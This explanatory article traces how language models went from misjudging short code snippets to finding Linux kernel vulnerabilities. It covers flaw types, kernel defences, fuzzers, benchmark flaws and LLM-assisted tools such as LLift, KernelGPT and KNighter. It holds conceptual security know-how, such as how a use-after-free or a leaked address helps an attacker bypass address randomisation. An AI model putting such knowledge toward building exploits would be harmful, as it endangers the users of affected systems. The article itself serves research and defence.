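# How language models became able to find security flaws in the Linux kernel, 2023 to 2026

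## What a kernel vulnerability is and what it takes to find one

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, most of its phones. The kernel runs with full privileges. It allocates memory and processor time, controls the disks and network cards, and keeps different users' programs separate. To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which enters the kernel through one of a few hundred fixed entry points. Since 2023, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have gone from misjudging short pieces of kernel code to finding flaws in it that people and older tools had missed.

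A kernel vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break a security rule. Most kernel bugs are not vulnerabilities. *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), a patch to the kernel's manual, set out which rules count. For instance, one user may not read another's private files or memory, and a user without administrator's permissions may not alter the kernel's memory or bring the machine down. The text is now a page of the manual, *The Linux Kernel threat model* (Linux kernel documentation). It excludes faults that only the administrator can cause and most crashes from mounting a corrupt disk image. Each disclosed vulnerability can get a public identifier, called a CVE. The kernel project has assigned its own CVEs since 2024.

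When a web browser crashes, the kernel cleans up after it and the rest of the machine keeps running, but nothing does the same for the kernel. A single kernel bug can corrupt any part of the system's state, sometimes silently, according to *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 140 papers and systems on kernel bugs. An attacker who can write to kernel memory can change the record of which user a program belongs to, and so become root, the administrator account that may do anything. This is a local privilege escalation if the attacker started as an ordinary user of the machine. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as root rights. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, usually by crashing the kernel.

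### The main kinds of flaw

Most of the kernel is written in C, which leaves programmers to keep track of how big each piece of memory is, which code still needs it, and when to free it. Bai and colleagues attribute roughly 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs, including the kernel, to memory errors. The examples below are invented.

A *buffer overflow* is a write past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Suppose a driver reserves 64 bytes for a device's name and then copies in whatever name the device sends. A 100-byte name overwrites the next 36 bytes, which may hold an address that the kernel will later jump to.

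In a *use-after-free*, code keeps using memory that the kernel has already released. Suppose two programs share a network connection. The kernel counts the connection's users and releases its record of the connection when the count reaches zero. If one path through the code fails to count the second program, the count reaches zero as soon as the first program stops using the connection. The kernel then releases the record while the second program still has a reference to it. By the time that program sends something, the memory may belong to another object, perhaps one whose contents an attacker chose.

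A *race condition* is a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order. Suppose the kernel reads a length from a program's memory, checks that it is at most 64, and then reads it again to do the copying. If another thread of the program raises the number above 64 between the two reads, the kernel copies too much data even though the check passed. Each thread behaves correctly when run alone. Many use-after-frees are also races, because one processor releases the memory and another then uses it.

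*Use of uninitialised memory* means reading memory before anything has written a proper value there. Suppose the kernel prepares a 32-byte answer for a program but fills in only 28 bytes. The last four still hold whatever was there before, and the program receives them. Under Tarreau's rules, a small leak like this, which the attacker cannot control, is not a security bug on its own. It can still help an attacker exploit a different flaw, because of the defences modern kernels use.

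Those defences are built on the assumption that some flaws will remain. *Kernel Self-Protection*, in the Linux kernel documentation, takes as its worst case an ordinary user who can already read and write kernel memory at will. On Intel and AMD processors, SMEP stops the kernel from executing code in an ordinary program's memory. SMAP stops it from reading or writing such memory except where the kernel's code explicitly allows it. Address randomisation, or KASLR, loads the kernel at a different place at each start, so that an attacker does not know which addresses to target. A stack canary is a secret value that overflowing data would have to overwrite to reach a function's return address, and the kernel checks it before the function returns. The last two work only while the kernel's location and the canary's value stay secret. Kees Cook wrote in *;login:* (2017) that a single leaked offset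 makes the memory layout predictable again, and that attackers had already found many local ways to leak it.

### Why the kernel is hard to audit

The kernel's size is one reason its vulnerabilities are hard to find. Version 7.2 has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Drivers make up more than half of the code, and a new version adds about 400,000 lines on average, as Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Many drivers run only when a particular device is present, which makes them harder to test.

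For anyone reading the code, other properties of the kernel matter more than its size. The kernel runs on all processors at once, so a function that is correct by itself may fail when other code runs at the same time. Much of what makes kernel code correct is convention that no test encodes, such as the order in which to take locks, which code owns an object, and when code may sleep. Objects in the kernel also outlive the system call that created them, so one call can leave a bad state that makes a later call fail, and the code for the two calls may be in different files. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 kernel bugs that developers had fixed after automated testing found them. In 10.3% of cases the fix was outside the directory where the kernel had crashed, and in 4.2% it was in another subsystem. One crash occurred in the code that parses options for mounting a disk, but the mistake was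 in the layer that connects security modules, where a return value did not have the same meaning for every module.

Bugs of this sort can go unfixed for years. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced each of 125,183 kernel bugs from its fix back to the change that introduced it. The average gap was 2.1 years overall, 3.2 years for use-after-frees and 5.1 years for race conditions. One buffer overflow lasted 20.7 years. The data cover only the roughly 28% of fixes that record which change introduced the bug, and most of these bugs were probably never vulnerabilities, so the figures are better for comparing kinds of bug than for estimating how long an attacker has to exploit one.

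### The tools before language models

Other developers review every kernel change on a mailing list. They know unwritten rules that no older tool takes into account. But there are too few reviewers, and they mostly see the change itself, not everything that depends on it. In 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock by removing a call that lowered a usage count. The patch also left the count too high in a rare case, and by Qu's account nobody noticed for 19 years. A test script had to run in a loop for about 20 minutes to trigger the bug.

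Static analysis looks for bugs by examining code without running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Testing Guide* describes three static analysis tools. Sparse checks types and locks. Coccinelle searches for code that matches patterns someone has written. Smatch follows values through the code to determine, for example, how big a buffer is or whether a user controls the index into it. All three can examine code that no test ever runs, but they also produce false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist.

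*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) traces many of these alarms to shortcuts that the tools must take because the kernel is so large. An analyser that does not work out which conditions hold on a given path will report a number as unchecked even when a function elsewhere has already limited it. Kernel programmers also deliberately write code that looks wrong, such as code that accesses memory past the declared end of a structure. A common remedy is to discard every path that checks the value, whatever the check does. This reduces false alarms but also discards real bugs in which the check is present but wrong.

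Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The main fuzzer for the Linux kernel is Google's syzkaller, which the syzbot service has run continuously on current kernels since 2017. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) describes how syzkaller works. It builds short programs out of system calls, using hand-written descriptions of what each call accepts. It runs them on a test kernel and records which parts of the kernel's code they reached. It keeps the programs that reached something new or caused a crash, alters them slightly, and runs them again. Syzbot had reported more than 13,500 bugs by late 2025, according to *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by its developers Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues.

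Many memory errors do not crash anything when they happen, so a fuzzer alone would miss them. The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN) turns them into crashes. According to *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* in the Linux kernel documentation, the tool's main debugging mode reserves an eighth of the kernel's memory for a map in which each byte records which of eight corresponding bytes the code may use. The compiler inserts a check of this map before each memory access. KASAN also delays the reuse of freed memory, so that a late access lands on memory still marked as free. Its report shows where the bad access happened and, for a use-after-free, where the kernel allocated and freed the object. This mode slows the kernel considerably and uses a lot of memory, so it is meant for testing. Related tools detect data races (KCSAN) and uninitialised values (KMSAN).

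The combination misses some bugs. Each type of bug needs its own checker, as *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) notes, so a missing permission check, which corrupts no memory, can go undetected. The combination also can't reach code that has no system-call description. Bursey and colleagues describe a memory leak in the nilfs file system that dated from 2014. Syzbot found it 57 days after someone wrote the descriptions, in 2020. They estimate that, on average, a bug existed for 405 days before syzbot reported it, and that syzbot could not have found it for 331 of those days.

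Even where descriptions exist, coverage feedback eventually stops leading the fuzzer to new code. Payer (2026) judged that syzbot's coverage of the kernel had essentially stopped growing, though *Beyond Edge Coverage* (2026) reports that syzkaller still finds more than 100 bugs a month. Syzkaller is weak on code whose behavior depends on earlier calls. In SMB, the protocol for sharing files over a network, a client must complete a handshake before it can create a file, and after syzkaller has learned the handshake, almost nothing it tries reaches new code. The field in which the client requests particular access rights matters a great deal for security, but syzkaller's measure of progress does not reflect it. Races are also hard to find because replaying the same calls may not reproduce the same timing. Among the fixed bugs that Bai and colleagues studied, 44.7% of the concurrency bugs had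 no program that reproduced them, compared with 22.4% of the rest.

### Precision, recall and rare flaws

Recall is the share of real flaws that a detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so neither number means much without the other. Precision also depends heavily on how rare the flaws are.

Take 10,000 functions of which 10 are vulnerable. A detector catches 70% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. That makes 7 true reports and, out of 9,990 sound functions, 2,997 false ones. Precision is 7 / 3,004, or about 0.2%. A maintainer who gave each report ten minutes would spend 500 hours on seven flaws. In general, if *b* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound functions that the detector wrongly flags,

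precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When the base rate *b* is one in a thousand, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate *f*. With recall at 70% and *f* at 30%, precision is about 0.2%. Raising recall to 100% increases it only to 0.3%, while cutting *f* to 1% increases it to about 6.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to published scores. Qu trained CodeBERT, an early language model for source code, to spot changes that introduce bugs. It caught 89% of them but also flagged 48% of the harmless changes, a rate Qu called unusable. A second model, with 51 hand-made features added, caught 92.2% of the bad changes and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, and 98.7% of its flags were correct. These three figures are consistent only if about half of the changes in the test were bad. If one change in a thousand were bad, about 7% of the same model's flags would be correct.

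### Five levels of success

"Finding a vulnerability" can therefore mean very different things, and results are comparable only when they reach the same level.

1. *Flag suspicious code.* The tool names a function or a change as probably vulnerable. On a test where half the samples are bad, guessing scores 50%.
2. *Locate and explain the flaw.* It points to the faulty lines and gives the right reason. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation fails here.
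3. *Trigger it.* It produces an input that makes the fault happen in a running kernel, typically with a KASAN report as evidence. This settles whether there is a bug. It does not settle whether the bug is a vulnerability, since the trigger may need rights that only root has.
4. *Exploit it with the usual defences on.* It turns the fault into a gain, normally root, on a kernel with SMEP, SMAP and address randomisation enabled. A crash may be far from this: the attacker needs control over what the kernel overwrites, and often a leaked address as well.
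5. *Write a correct fix.* The patch removes the cause, leaves no variant of the flaw behind and breaks nothing else.

Fixing a flaw, the fifth level, does not require exploiting it, the fourth, since developers routinely fix flaws that nobody has exploited. Fixing is not easy for people either, since at least 4.1% of the fixes in the collection of Bai and colleagues repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. The survey also compares locating with fixing directly. Eleven set-ups built on language models were given 80 crashes and had to find where to make the changes themselves. They edited at least one correct file in 55% to 66% of cases, and the best of them fixed five of the 80. Models that received the exact functions to change fixed two. The crashes were hard ones, where the developers' own first fix had needed revision, and the models could not compile and test their patches, but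 a high score for locating flaws is still poor evidence that a model can repair them.

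## 2023 and 2024: models that called repaired code vulnerable

Researchers first tested chat models at the lowest of the five levels, flagging suspicious code. They asked a model whether a piece of code contained a vulnerability, then asked the same about the code after its developers had fixed it. A model that has found the flaw should answer yes for the first version and no for the second. The models of 2023 and 2024 usually gave both versions the same answer, which for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was mostly yes.

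### Eight models and 228 pieces of code

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, three sizes of Meta's Code Llama, and the open model StarChat. They wrote 17 prompts, some with only the question and others with a definition of the flaw, solved examples, or instructions to work through the code step by step as a security expert would. Every prompt named the kind of flaw to look for, which made the task easier than a real audit.

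Of the 228 pieces of code, 48 were short programs that the team wrote in C and Python, half of them flawed and half repaired. Guessing would get about 24 right. GPT-4 got 27 right with the plainest prompt and 43 with its best ones. The other models' best results ranged from 27 to 37. GPT-4's 43 is inflated because the team picked the best of the 17 prompts after trying them all on the same 48 programs.

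One of these programs replaces special characters in a text with longer codes. Its buffer allows four characters of output for each character of input, but an ampersand becomes five, so a text full of ampersands overflows it. The team gave the models this program and its repaired version ten times each. With five of the six basic prompts, the largest Code Llama model called both versions vulnerable every time. GPT-4, given the plainest prompt, called both safe every time. Across all the programs, most models did poorly on the repaired versions.

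Some right answers came with wrong reasons. One PaLM 2 model correctly called the ampersand program vulnerable, but wrongly explained that the program never checks the length of the text. In another run with the same prompt, it called the program safe. The smallest Code Llama gave 416 right answers over all the prompts, 35 of them with a wrong reason. That count is rough because GPT-4 and two measures of text similarity graded the explanations by majority vote, and the team found 7 mistakes when it checked 100 of the grades by hand.

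The team also made edits that leave a flaw unchanged, such as renaming a function, adding spaces or inserting code that never runs. It found that renaming functions or variables or adding library calls could make PaLM 2 answer wrongly in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. The effect depended a lot on the edit and the prompt. When the team renamed flawed functions "non_vulnerable", the largest Code Llama went from right to wrong on 9 of 12 programs, while GPT-4 with the same plain prompt changed none of its right answers. But even with its best prompt, GPT-4 missed 5 of 9 flawed programs once they contained a call to a function that programmers commonly use to clean up input, though the call did not remove the flaw.

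Thirty of the pieces of code were real. They came from 15 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, after the models' training data ended, each in its flawed and its fixed version. Five of the 15 were in the Linux kernel:

| Vulnerability | Kind of flaw | Lines in the original file | Lines in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-40283 | use-after-free | about 1,900 | 515 |
| CVE-2023-42753 | integer overflow (a number too large for its storage) | 628 | 623 |
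| CVE-2023-42754 | use of an empty address | about 3,700 | 177 |
| CVE-2023-45863 | write outside a buffer | about 1,100 | 565 |
| CVE-2023-45871 | write outside a buffer | about 10,100 | 386 |

One of the models could read only 6,144 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the team shortened the files by removing comments and every function that neither called the flawed function nor was called by it. Every model gave wrong answers on several of the 15 cases, and models frequently called the fixed versions vulnerable. Solved examples, which had helped on the hand-written programs, did not help here. Since 2025, more capable models have found previously unknown kernel flaws.

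### Why earlier scores had looked better

Other researchers had reported much higher scores, mostly for smaller models that they had trained specially for the task. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, traced much of the difference to the data. Researchers usually built test sets by collecting commits that fix vulnerabilities and labeling every function those commits changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable, for example to pass along a new argument. When the team examined 50 functions labeled vulnerable in CodeXGLUE, a widely used set, only 24% were. An earlier check of another set, BigVul, had found 25%. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a model could identify them from memory.

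Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They labeled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and put the newest code in the test data, so that no model would train on code newer than the code it was tested on.

StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul but, without retraining, only 3.09% on PrimeVul. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) The comparison is a little harsh, because training the model on PrimeVul raised the score to 18.05%, and because only about one in 37 functions in PrimeVul's test data is vulnerable, which lowers any detector's precision. But even the retrained model missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions when it was limited to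 one false alarm per 200 sound ones.

### Two versions of one function

A model can score well on a mixed set of functions through shortcuts unrelated to the flaws, such as flagging long functions. Pairing each vulnerable function with its fixed version removes most of these shortcuts. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) introduced an early set of such pairs, from FFmpeg and QEMU. Ding and colleagues included pairs in PrimeVul, keeping only those whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both versions correctly.

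| Model and prompt | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7% | 13.8% | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 flagged 76.8% of the vulnerable functions and 73.4% of the repaired ones as vulnerable, according to the column totals. GPT-3.5 called almost every function safe.

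A coin would get both versions right in 25% of pairs, so Ding and colleagues described GPT-4 as no better than guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, give a better comparison. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags any function with probability *p*. Then the chance that it gets both versions right is

*p*(1 − *p*),

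and the chance that it gets both wrong is the same. Subtracting the second share from the first therefore gives zero for every such detector, whatever its *p*. For GPT-4 the difference was 3.4 percentage points with two examples and 4.6 when it reasoned step by step, so it did slightly better than guessing. It fell below the coin's 25% because its two answers were not independent. The two versions are nearly the same text, and GPT-4 responded mostly to what they have in common.

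Later models have beaten GPT-4's 12.9% when they can also read the rest of the program. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the whole repository for each of 200 PrimeVul pairs, and it got 42.0% of the pairs right. Models that see only the function have improved much less. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 only the functions from 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got 9%, 8% and 18% of the pairs right, respectively.

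Results on kernel code are similar. *Vul-RAG* (2024) introduced PairVul, a set of 4,314 pairs, all from the Linux kernel. The Vul-RAG method gives a model the function along with written knowledge drawn from earlier kernel flaws. According to *PatchCon* (2026), Vul-RAG with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, judged about 60% of the functions correctly but only 19.5% of the pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 200 PairVul pairs to newer models without this added knowledge. Opus 4.8 got 19% of the pairs right, Grok 4.3 got 18% and GPT-5.2 got 12%.

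### Where the reasoning failed

In *To Err is Machine* (2024), Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues examined how models reached their verdicts. They tested 14 models, using several kinds of prompt, on 386 vulnerable functions and their fixes from SVEN, a dataset with hand-checked labels. No model scored more than five percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4-turbo gave the same answer for the vulnerable and fixed versions in 67.4% of pairs.

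The team then read 300 answers in which a model had called a function vulnerable and explained why. The answers came from the 100 shortest programs, whose code was comparatively easy to follow. More than half contained a mistake. The most common mistake was misreading checks, the lines that test whether an index is within a buffer or whether an address is empty. Models explained such a check in 159 answers and got it wrong in 80. For instance, StarChat warned that a function might use an empty address, although the function had handled that case three lines earlier. Misreading checks matters a great deal in a test that pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version, because many fixes add a check.

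Grading this kind of reasoning is difficult for people too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 warned that a size calculation in Little CMS, a colour-management library, could exceed what a 32-bit number can hold. Steenhoek and colleagues marked the warning as false because they thought that even the largest possible result would fit, but the warning may well have been right. The code first limits two counts to 32,766 each. On a machine with 8-byte addresses, the largest result is then 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion, while a 32-bit number can hold only about 4.3 billion. The result printed in the paper is what remains after such an overflow.

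The team also tried to fix the weakness by using a separate program to mark where an address could be empty and where the code checked for this, then adding these notes to the prompt. Three models then made 15% to 70% fewer mistakes about checks, but they did not become significantly better at finding flaws, presumably because they still failed at later steps, such as working out how two variables relate. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Steenhoek and colleagues doubted that more training data and larger models would be enough, but they named OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, as a promising approach.

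Later models of that kind have surpassed GPT-4-turbo, as the flaws they have found in the kernel show. They still make mistakes when they explain a verdict. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested models including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found flawed reasoning in 2,846 of 4,560 answers. The most common errors for every model were misunderstanding the code and faulty logic.

### A kernel function and its fix

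One kernel flaw shows why such pairs are hard. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) prints the function behind CVE-2019-19079, which belongs to the kernel's code for passing messages between the processors of a Qualcomm chip. A program hands the function a message, and the function does the following:

1. It reserves a buffer as long as the message.
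2. It copies the message into the buffer. If the copying fails, it returns an error.
3. It passes the buffer to a second function, which delivers the message, and then returns.

The function never releases the buffer, so each call seems to use up a little memory permanently. A program that repeats the call often enough could exhaust the machine's memory. The fix releases the buffer before the error return and after the delivery.

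Whether this is a flaw depends on code outside the function. The copying routine might release the buffer when it fails, or the delivery function might keep the buffer and release it later, as is common in the kernel. Neither does, so the memory leaks. But if the delivery function did keep the buffer, the original code would be correct on that path, and the "repaired" version would release the buffer too early, causing a use-after-free, which is more serious than the leak. The labels for the two versions would then have to be swapped, although their text would be unchanged. Given only this function, a model can at best identify a possible leak and guess what the other functions do.

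Many fixes are small in this way. For each of their 200 vulnerable functions, Pinzger and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the fix and the public description of the flaw, and asked it to identify the statements an attacker could exploit. Two of the researchers then checked its choices by hand. In 113 of the functions, the fix left all of these statements unchanged, and 58 of the fixes only inserted code, typically a check before the dangerous operation. The dangerous line is therefore often in both versions, and a model that recognises it but overlooks the check will flag both.

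### Could anyone have passed the test?

Ding and colleagues conceded that the single-function test "may be asking an impossible question". In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) studied functions from the most popular test sets and found that more than 90% could not be judged without knowing how the rest of the program calls them. One example function divides by a number it receives from its caller. It crashes if the number is zero, but every caller might rule that out first. Of 81 papers on the subject in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, 88% asked models to judge functions in isolation.

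If the functions do not contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable, something else must explain the high scores in those papers. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function, and it scored about as well as the best published detectors.

Favouring fixes that change a single function, as PrimeVul does, does not avoid the problem. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives two flaws with single-function fixes that nobody could recognise without knowing the callers or what else runs at the same time. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) instead proposes asking the model what would have to be true elsewhere for the function to be unsafe, for example that some caller passes a zero. The grader then compares this condition with the known cause.

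The objection is right about the low scores on pairs, which are weak evidence of what a model could do with the whole kernel, but it does not explain the other failures. Renaming a function changes nothing about its callers, so a verdict that changes with the name was not based on the code's behaviour. In the study by Steenhoek and colleagues, models misread checks that were in the text they had been given. Most of the programs that Ullah and colleagues wrote themselves had no missing callers, but models still called repaired ones vulnerable.

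Cichoń and Dmitruk found a further sign that models were not using all the information they had. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models. When the vulnerable and repaired versions were equally long, it ranked the vulnerable one as more suspect in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The models' own written verdicts scored at most 57% on the same measure across the full set of pairs. The classifier relied on code that fixes add, so it may have learned only that repaired functions contain more checks, and its result doesn't show that the models recognised the flaws.

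The study by Pinzger and colleagues shows how surrounding code helps. One agent searches the repository and lists suspicious statements, and a second traces the source of the data in each statement before confirming it or ruling it out. Opus 5.5 reached 42.0% this way. Under a more lenient rule that also grades the explanation, it got 75.5% of the pairs right. Two things limit the comparison with 2024. Most of the flaws became public in 2021 or 2022, so the model may have seen the fixes during training. The kernel supplied 68 of the 414 usable pairs, but the team took at most ten from any project, so the results are mostly about other software.

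Even with the extra context, the four models in that study reported flaws in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions. OpenAI's o3 still produced many false reports when it examined kernel code in May 2025. Some reports on repaired functions may be correct, because a function can contain a second flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A program that triggers the second flaw in a running kernel can prove that it exists, which labels based on past fixes cannot do.

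## 2023 to 2025: models as parts of static analysers and fuzzers

Models of the same generation did find new kernel bugs when researchers gave them a smaller job. A conventional tool chose the code for the model to examine or tested the model's output, and the model answered one narrow question. By their makers' counts, four systems built this way between 2023 and 2025 found 133 previously unknown bugs, most of them in drivers. Kernel developers confirmed at least 102 of the bugs.

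### LLift: warnings that static analysis left undecided

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLift, which gives GPT-4 the warnings that an older tool, UBITect, had dropped. UBITect looks for uses of uninitialised variables in the kernel. Its first stage is fast but crude, and it produced about 140,000 warnings. The second stage uses symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out what must be true for the program to reach each line. UBITect dropped about 40% of the warnings because this stage ran out of time (ten minutes) or memory (two gigabytes).

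One of these warnings concerned a function that reads the four numbers of an internet address from a text. The function calls a standard routine, sscanf, which returns how many values it read. The function uses the four numbers only if that count is at least four, so the warning is a false alarm. Symbolic execution could not establish this because sscanf loops over a text of unknown length, which creates too many paths to follow. sscanf appears many times in GPT-4's training data, and the model can summarise its effect without following every path.

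LLift divides the question into steps:

1. GPT-4 names the call that should set the variable, and the condition under which the program goes on to use it. Here the condition is that sscanf returned at least four.
2. In a new conversation, GPT-4 receives that condition and lists the variables that the call must have set whenever the condition holds. If GPT-4 needs the code of another function, it requests it in a fixed format and LLift supplies it.
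3. GPT-4 reviews its answers in both conversations against a list of rules. LLift runs each case several times and takes the majority verdict.
4. LLift reports a bug unless the verdict is that the call must have set the variable.

The team tried this on 1,000 of the leftover warnings, all from Linux 4.14. LLift removed 182 automatically because they involved no call that sets the variable. It reported 26 of the other 818 as bugs, and 13 of those were real. The team checked 300 of the warnings that LLift had rejected and found no missed bugs. If LLift missed none at all, one in every 63 of the 818 warnings was a real bug, and LLift wrongly flagged 13 of the 805 harmless ones, or 1.6%. GPT-4 had flagged most of the repaired functions in PrimeVul. The two tasks differ a lot, but they show how much easier a narrow question can be.

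According to the paper's introduction, the team confirmed all 13 bugs with the Linux community, but according to its results section, the team had submitted patches for four and received confirmation for those. The paper lists no CVEs. Twelve of the 13 bugs were in drivers, and most involved a value that a failed hardware read might leave unset. An ordinary user usually can't make a device fail on demand, so probably few of these bugs were vulnerabilities.

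### KernelGPT: descriptions for the fuzzer

A person still had to check LLift's reports. A fuzzer's reports come with evidence that the kernel misbehaved, but syzkaller depends on its system-call descriptions. Drivers are the hardest to describe. Thousands of driver operations share one system call, ioctl, which takes the address of some data and a number that selects the operation. The layout of the data depends on the number. To test a driver, syzkaller needs the name of the device file, the valid numbers and the data layout for each number.

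*KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to write these descriptions from the source code of Linux 6.7. A simple program first finds the functions that handle calls to drivers and network sockets. GPT-4 then works out the operation numbers, the data layouts, and which calls need the result of an earlier one. It can request missing code for up to five rounds. Syzkaller's own tools check the description, and GPT-4 tries to repair any errors they report.

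The device mapper, a driver that combines disks into virtual ones, shows why earlier automation had trouble. SyzDescribe, which used hand-written rules, took the device's name from the field where drivers usually put it. The device mapper puts its name in another field, which overrides the first, so SyzDescribe described a device file that doesn't exist. It also missed that the driver alters the operation number before comparing it. GPT-4 got both right, and syzkaller then found three new bugs in the driver, two of which received CVEs.

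Of 359 handlers loaded in the test kernel, 141 lacked at least one description. KernelGPT produced valid descriptions for 127 of them, 42 only after repair, while SyzDescribe did so for 20. KernelGPT wrote 532 new system-call descriptions, on top of the 3,903 that syzkaller already had. This cost $34 and took 4.7 hours of computing. The team checked 313 descriptions by hand and found three with a wrong operation number and nine with a wrong data type. Syzkaller's developers asked for one of the descriptions and adopted it after changing one word.

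In 24-hour runs, the new descriptions increased the amount of kernel code that syzkaller reached by only 2.3%. But much of the newly reached code had never been fuzzed properly, and syzkaller found 24 new bugs. Developers confirmed 21 and fixed 12, and 11 received CVEs. Several of the 24 were memory leaks, hangs or internal warnings, but they also included a use-after-free in the driver that lets devices connected by HDMI control each other. A false-positive rate in the usual sense does not apply, because a wrong description mostly wastes fuzzing time.

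### KNighter: checkers made from old patches

Every fix in the kernel's history shows a mistake that someone may have made elsewhere too. One patch added a missing check after a call to devm_kzalloc, a routine that reserves memory for a driver and returns an empty address if it fails. The routine appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel code, in about 5,400 files. Having a model read all those files would be expensive, and it would have to read them again for the next patch. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead used OpenAI's o3-mini to write a small program, called a checker, that searches for the mistake. Each checker runs inside the Clang Static Analyzer, a conventional tool that follows the paths through C code.

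KNighter works as follows:

1. o3-mini reads the patch and the functions it changed, and describes the mistake.
2. It plans a checker and then writes it. If the checker does not compile, the model gets the error messages and repairs it.
3. KNighter runs the checker on the code before and after the patch. The checker passes only if it gives more warnings before the patch than after it, and fewer than 50 after it.
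4. A checker that passes scans the whole kernel. If it gives many warnings, o3-mini judges five of them, and if more than one looks false, it revises the checker. The revised version has to pass step 3 again.

Step 3 is close to the paired test that GPT-4 had failed on PrimeVul, and the checkers often failed it too. In 207 attempts the checker did not distinguish the two versions, flagging neither in 173 and both in 34. But because the repaired version is known, KNighter can use the test as a filter. It discards a bad checker and tries again, up to ten times per patch, at an average cost of $0.24 per patch.

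From 61 patches covering ten kinds of bug, KNighter produced 39 checkers that passed, and 37 of these gave a manageable number of warnings or mostly plausible ones. Sixteen of the 37 reported nothing. The other 21 produced 90 reports after o3-mini had sorted their warnings, and 61 of these were real bugs and 29 were false. The paper's false-positive rate of 32.2% is the share of reports that were false, not the share of sound code that was flagged, and its introduction gives the rate as about 35%. In 18 of the 29 false reports, the checker targeted the right mistake but mishandled the conditions for it, for example by overlooking an earlier check of the same address.

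After KNighter was given another 100 patches for null-pointer dereferences, its total came to 92 new bugs in kernel versions 6.9 to 6.15. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 received CVEs. The bugs were 4.3 years old on average. Yang and colleagues also ran Smatch, the hand-written kernel analyser, on the same code. None of its 4,840 errors and warnings matched the real bugs KNighter had found.

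The devm_kzalloc checker found three more missing checks, one of which became CVE-2024-50103. Such a bug crashes the kernel only when a memory allocation fails, so it may not be easy to exploit despite having a CVE. Another checker, made from a fix to one network driver, found a use-after-free in a different driver, dm9000, which freed its device's record during removal and then read from it. This bug became CVE-2025-21715. But null-pointer dereferences, the type of bug that the missing checks cause, were the most common overall, and KNighter produced no valid checker from four of seven use-after-free patches and three of five buffer-overflow patches. The team attributes these failures to the difficulty of working out buffer sizes and the effects of concurrent threads without running the code.

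### BugLens: a filter for false alarms

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* describes BugLens, in which a model judges warnings as in LLift, but for a broader class of bugs. The warnings come from Suture and a set of CodeQL rules, which trace user-controlled values to places where they could do damage, such as a buffer index. The two tools analysed the drivers of an Android kernel based on Linux 4.14, where Suture gave 251 warnings, about 90% of them false.

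BugLens first asks o3-mini what would happen if an attacker could set the value to anything and the code never checked it. This removes harmless cases, such as arithmetic on the kernel's clock that programmers expect to overflow. For the remaining warnings, the model collects every check on the value and works out what each one does on each path. For instance, a function that limits a number only when some setting is on gives no protection when the setting is off. The prompts also stress a distinction that models often missed. If code rejects values that are too large, any value that passes the check is small enough, but if it replaces a large value with a smaller one, the original may still be too large.

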